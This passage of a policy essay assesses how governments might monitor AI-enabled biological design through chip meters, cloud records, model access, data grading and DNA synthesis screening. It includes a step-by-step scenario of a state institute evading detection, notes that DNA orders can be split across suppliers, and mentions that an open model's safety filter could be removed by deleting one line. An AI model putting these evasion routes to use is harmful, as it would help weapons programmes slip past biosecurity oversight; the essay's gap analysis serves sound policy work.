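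A rough calculation suggests that a weapons programme could run many AI agents at once on a small number of chips, perhaps too few for a supplier or a government to notice. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese general model with published weights, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a thousand agents that each produced a million tokens a day would need 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. One modern AI chip could perform that many at peak speed, although the model would not fit in a single chip's memory.

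Real agents need more computing than this, because chips run well below their peak when they generate text and agents spend much of their time reading. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, the programme would need about 90 chips. Eleven eight-chip servers would cost roughly $3 million to $4 million at 2025 prices. A state could buy them, through an intermediary if necessary. A small group would probably have to rent, and the rental company would at least know who was paying. Controls on computing might therefore hinder small groups more than states, whereas American officials designed the supercomputer controls with states in mind.

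Restricting future training runs would also leave existing general models in circulation. Llama 3.1, which took 3.64 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and DeepSeek V3 both have published weights. A thousand AI agents could produce far more designs than a laboratory could test. The agents might be better than people at choosing which designs to test, but the programme would still have to make and measure the ones they chose.

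Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on computing do not work well against small, specialised models with dangerous abilities, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. That exemption would cover RoseTTAFold and most other biological design tools in use today.

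## Choosing what to monitor in biological design

A limit on computers would miss most small biological models because they need so little computing, but their users also depend on other suppliers. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes AI, biological data and manufacturing as layers of one stack that turns biological information into designs and eventually physical products. At each layer, some company or archive could keep a record of its customers.

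A government deciding what to monitor in biological design can check whether each option would repeat the failures of supercomputer export controls in the 1990s. Inspectors confirmed where a computer was but not what it ran. The companies that judged whether a buyer was suspect stood to profit from the sale. Buyers got past the limits by combining parts that each fell below them.

### Hardware

A location check can show where an AI chip is, but a monitor would also want to know what the chip is doing. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's low-level software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips and rated these counters the weakest kind of meter against a hostile owner.

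Nobody has built a working meter that resists tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that wide use would take another four years. If the firms had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, meters would have come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

Electricity is easier to measure. Training the large language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. A server with eight leading AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which would hardly show in a university's electricity bill. Even a large load does not show what the computers are being used for, since climate simulations and financial models also run for weeks at high power.

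Hardware monitoring would avoid one problem with the supercomputer export controls, because a chip could report directly and no salesman would have to judge the buyer. The other two problems would remain. A meter counts operations but doesn't show their purpose, and a laboratory adapting a protein model would stay far below any limit that spared ordinary researchers. A state could also use older chips or make its own, as China has.

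### Cloud customers and their records

A cloud provider keeps the computers it rents out, so it holds the usage logs and can cut a customer off. When companies exported supercomputers in the 1990s, the buyer's staff held the logs and the buyer's government could refuse an inspection visit. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network links, because they need this information for billing.

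These records reveal more than an embassy visit did, but still little about the purpose of the computing. Ansari reports that software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The software distinguishes training from other computing, but a monitor in biology would need to distinguish one kind of training from another.

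The provider can at least find out who is paying. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules. The department had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The order had also required reports on computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 modern AI chips, so the requirement did not apply to a biologist who rents eight chips.

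Since then, Washington has concentrated on large-scale use by China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

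The 1996 rules required exporters to decide whether a Chinese institute did military work. Finding out where a company has its headquarters is easier and does not depend on what the customer says about its research. But a front company's headquarters may not reveal who the real buyer is. Arzamas-16, the Russian weapons laboratory, bought its IBM computers through an intermediary, and a cloud provider may know as little about its customer's customer as Sun did about the institute in Changsha.

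Officials feared that advanced chips would be re-exported from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the new rule also requires licences to send them there, though it exempts many American-owned buyers. Hong Kong was the equivalent gap in the 1990s, and the government never closed it.

IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would remove a legal worry for a company that wanted to report, but a company that preferred to keep the customer could stay silent, as exporters could under the safeguards plans.

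Providers could also track small rentals that add up. Ansari describes a proposal for them to total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Biden's reporting threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, equals about 28,000 hours on one modern chip at peak speed. Adapting a published model on one chip for a week uses 168 chip-hours, or 0.6 per cent of that. A customer with a larger project could divide it among several providers so that none would see the total.

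### Access to models

Developers can keep a model on their own servers and let approved users send it questions. Moulange and colleagues call this structured access and consider it one of the seven most promising of the 25 measures they reviewed. The developer can record every request and answer, so it can know what each user did as well as who they were, which is a better record than any inspector had in the 1990s.

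The developer still has to judge its own customers without seeing intelligence about them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI developers need biological threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards, and that federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand them. American computer exporters had the same difficulty judging buyers until 1998, when Congress made them send the names of some buyers to agencies that could check them.

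None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer may know that somebody copied the file but not what that person does with it. Users can also remove safeguards from a copy. Moulange and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting one line of code. Evo 2's developers left dangerous data out of its training, which is harder to reverse because a user has to find the data and train the model further. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists making models that resist modification as an unsolved problem.

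American export law offers little help in choosing which biological design tools to monitor. Commerce's rules exempt most software that its author has posted publicly on the internet, while the State Department's rules for military items have no such exemption. Moulange and colleagues found it unclear how the two sets of rules applied to biological design tools. There is good reason for the exemption, since open publication lets other scientists check results, but it also meant that a company that needed a licence to sell a computer in 1996 could have given a program away without one.

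A state that wanted to avoid notice would use a published model or train its own, as university laboratories often can. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, recommends that the United States and China cooperate on common norms for open models that combine AI and biology. Such norms could influence what Chinese and American laboratories release, though neither government could easily tell what the other's military kept for itself.

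### Sensitive training data

The supercomputer controls worked best when a state lacked test data, which raises the question of whether governments could protect equivalent data in biology. Biden's 2023 order asked for a study of the security implications of biological data sets, especially those on pathogens. Some biosecurity researchers have since proposed grading data by risk, much as governments grade laboratories by the danger of the organisms they handle. Most data would stay open, and scientists would have to apply for access to the small share in the highest grades.

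The archive's record would show who received a data set and when, but not what they trained with it. This is the old problem of knowing where an object is but not how it is used. Reuel and colleagues list the verification of training data as another open problem. Shavit's method of repeating parts of the training would help only if the developer cooperated.

Scientists who graded their own results would face the same conflict of interest as the exporters, because a high grade would mean fewer readers and more paperwork. As with clustering, data sets that each deserve a low grade might deserve a high one when combined. Grading also can't retrieve data that thousands of people have already copied.

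A state programme can make its own measurements in secret. Data controls would slow it down, perhaps considerably for work on whole organisms, where few useful results are public. A small group without a suitable laboratory could not replace the missing data.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers biological data in separate findings and recommendations from those on AI tools and DNA. This division is sensible because a rule for data can still slow the next generation of models when the current ones are already public, although it has to be in place before the experiments are published.

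### Orders for synthetic DNA

A design becomes dangerous only when someone makes it, and most laboratories buy the DNA they need. Suppliers make it to order from a sequence the customer sends, so they see the customer's name, address and sequence. Screening software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match.

Nucleic acid screening started with the industry. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that attested that they screened.

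On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office, records. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

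- Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers.
- Approved suppliers must verify their customers and send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested.
- Suppliers and screeners must report suspicious orders to federal authorities, such as the FBI.
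- Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a tested screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Several of these rules avoid mistakes of the 1990s. Screeners examine the sequence itself, which is much better evidence of purpose than a computer's address was. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide for research institutions, describes the main change as a move from suppliers' own assurances to government verification. NIST will also try to trick screeners and suppliers to see whether they catch what they should, a test that Commerce's inspectors never applied to safeguards plans. The benchtop rule resembles the controlled-execution software that engineers designed for supercomputers in 1994, which would have let the machines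 run only approved programs.

The penalties are also more severe than losing a sale. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, a single violation can count against the whole institution, and false statements can lead to a fraud case.

The policy has a large gap because it applies only to people who take federal research money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can buy from any supplier. NTI notes that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

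Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that someone could split a dangerous sequence into small orders from different suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in Science. Upgrades and clusters posed a similar problem for supercomputer export controls. Each supplier would judge its own order correctly, but nobody would see all the orders. A central screener could in principle compare them, but only for the suppliers that used it.

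In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the benchtop rule applies to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories. She adds that scientists can alter an organism's DNA without ordering any. NIST may also lack the money to do its part. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that AI-designed sequences can escape traditional screening, which looks for resemblance to known threats. NTI wants NIST to test screeners against such sequences.

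Legislation could close the funding gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen its orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI hopes that Congress will merge House and Senate bills early in the session that begins in January 2027, and that the resulting law will also cover sales to foreign customers.

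The industry supports mandatory screening and recordkeeping for DNA orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American firms that make DNA. Computer manufacturers pressed for looser limits in the 1990s because each refused licence was a lost sale, but DNA companies refuse very few orders, and those that already pay for screening would gain from a law that made their cheaper competitors do the same.

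Screening everywhere would be a much larger task. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would screen effectively.

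A determined buyer would not choose a supplier at random, so the group also wants to keep buyers from learning which suppliers are lax. The American policy works against this because the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, and anyone can see who is missing. The government could not keep the list secret because researchers need it to obey the rules.

### One institute, three suppliers

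Suppose a state institute in a country under an American arms embargo wants to design proteins for a covert programme. It uses a trading company to rent eight AI chips in a third country for a month, and adapts a published model on them with its own laboratory results. It then produces designs on computers at home and orders the DNA from a domestic supplier. The table shows who could notice each step and what American rules required in late 2026.

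| Step | Who could notice | What they would see | American rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting the chips | The data centre | A trading company using 5,760 chip-hours | Licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies from the embargoed country; eight chips may not count |
| Downloading the model | The website that hosts it | One internet address among many thousands | None for most published software |
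| Adapting the model | The data centre | A workload that looks like AI training | No duty to find out its purpose |
| Producing designs | The institute | Everything | None |
| Ordering the DNA | The domestic supplier | The sequence and the institute's name | None |

The supplier has the most revealing record, but it answers to the same government as the institute. Foreign officials can get access to the data centre, but its records look like those of an ordinary company doing ordinary work. Anyone who had both records might understand what was going on, but no rule provides for combining them.

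Even if the institute ordered from an American company, the November policy would not oblige the company to screen the order, because the institute receives no American research funds. Many American suppliers would screen it anyway, and the law that NTI proposes would require them to.

The trading company probably offers the best chance of detection. If the data centre had to give its customers' names to an agency with access to intelligence, as exporters did under the ten-day rule, an official might recognise the company's name. That check would work only while the institute kept renting abroad, and since it needs only eight chips, it could soon buy its own.

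If three privately funded people took the same steps inside the United States, the FBI could obtain the records of the data centre, the website and the DNA supplier with a court order. It would lack a reason to request them, but a report from the supplier would give it one. Mandatory screening could therefore lead to an investigation of an order that would otherwise go unnoticed, though it would hardly affect the state institute.

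### Controls that can bind a state

The supercomputer controls had some power over governments because they withheld a product that those governments could not make. Biology has few such products. A state can train staff, run experiments, produce DNA and use published models without outside help. The exceptions are the thousands of advanced chips needed for the largest general models and, for states that cannot build equivalent models, the best models that companies keep on their servers. Export licences and restricted access can therefore constrain some states, but neither limits the use of the small specialised tools.

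DNA screening mainly affects individuals and small groups, but it may spread abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This would give Washington more leverage than it had over CoCom's members, because each supplier could decide for itself without waiting for a treaty. Screening would still miss a government laboratory that makes its own DNA. Other countries would need the kind of declarations and inspections now under discussion for the Biological Weapons Convention to monitor that laboratory.

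A single set of controls is unlikely to work for both groups. In discussions held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants said that general language models could help more people, including malicious ones, with biological problems. Others thought that biological design tools could increase what already sophisticated groups can do. The organisation concluded that this combination complicates the "one-size-fits-all" approaches common in controls on weapons of mass destruction. American officials in the 1990s had a simpler task because they were concerned almost entirely with states.

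### Comparisons with nuclear controls

Writers on AI have compared it more often with nuclear materials, which governments control by treaty and inspection, than with the computers used to simulate weapons. Ansari quotes Haydn Belfield, who describes the American chip restrictions as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. Belfield has proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

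Ansari uses the same comparison to argue that chips need only reveal tampering, not prevent it. IAEA inspectors do not need tamper-proof equipment, because they can act if they see that someone has tampered with it. This standard suits large data centres, whose owners might declare their chips to show that they are keeping an agreement, but it would not help with an undeclared server.

Moulange and colleagues argue against extending this approach to biological tools, which many small laboratories around the world develop and often give away. A regulator would have far more developers to watch, and a developer could move to a country with looser rules. The objection would apply equally to a revived MTOPS limit.

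Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss analogies for the risks of combining AI with biology, but only one of the five main chapters that follow their survey of threats is about prevention. The others cover detecting an outbreak, identifying who caused it, responding and recovering. Gronvall likewise calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures would also help in a natural epidemic, and they do not require a government to find the design first.
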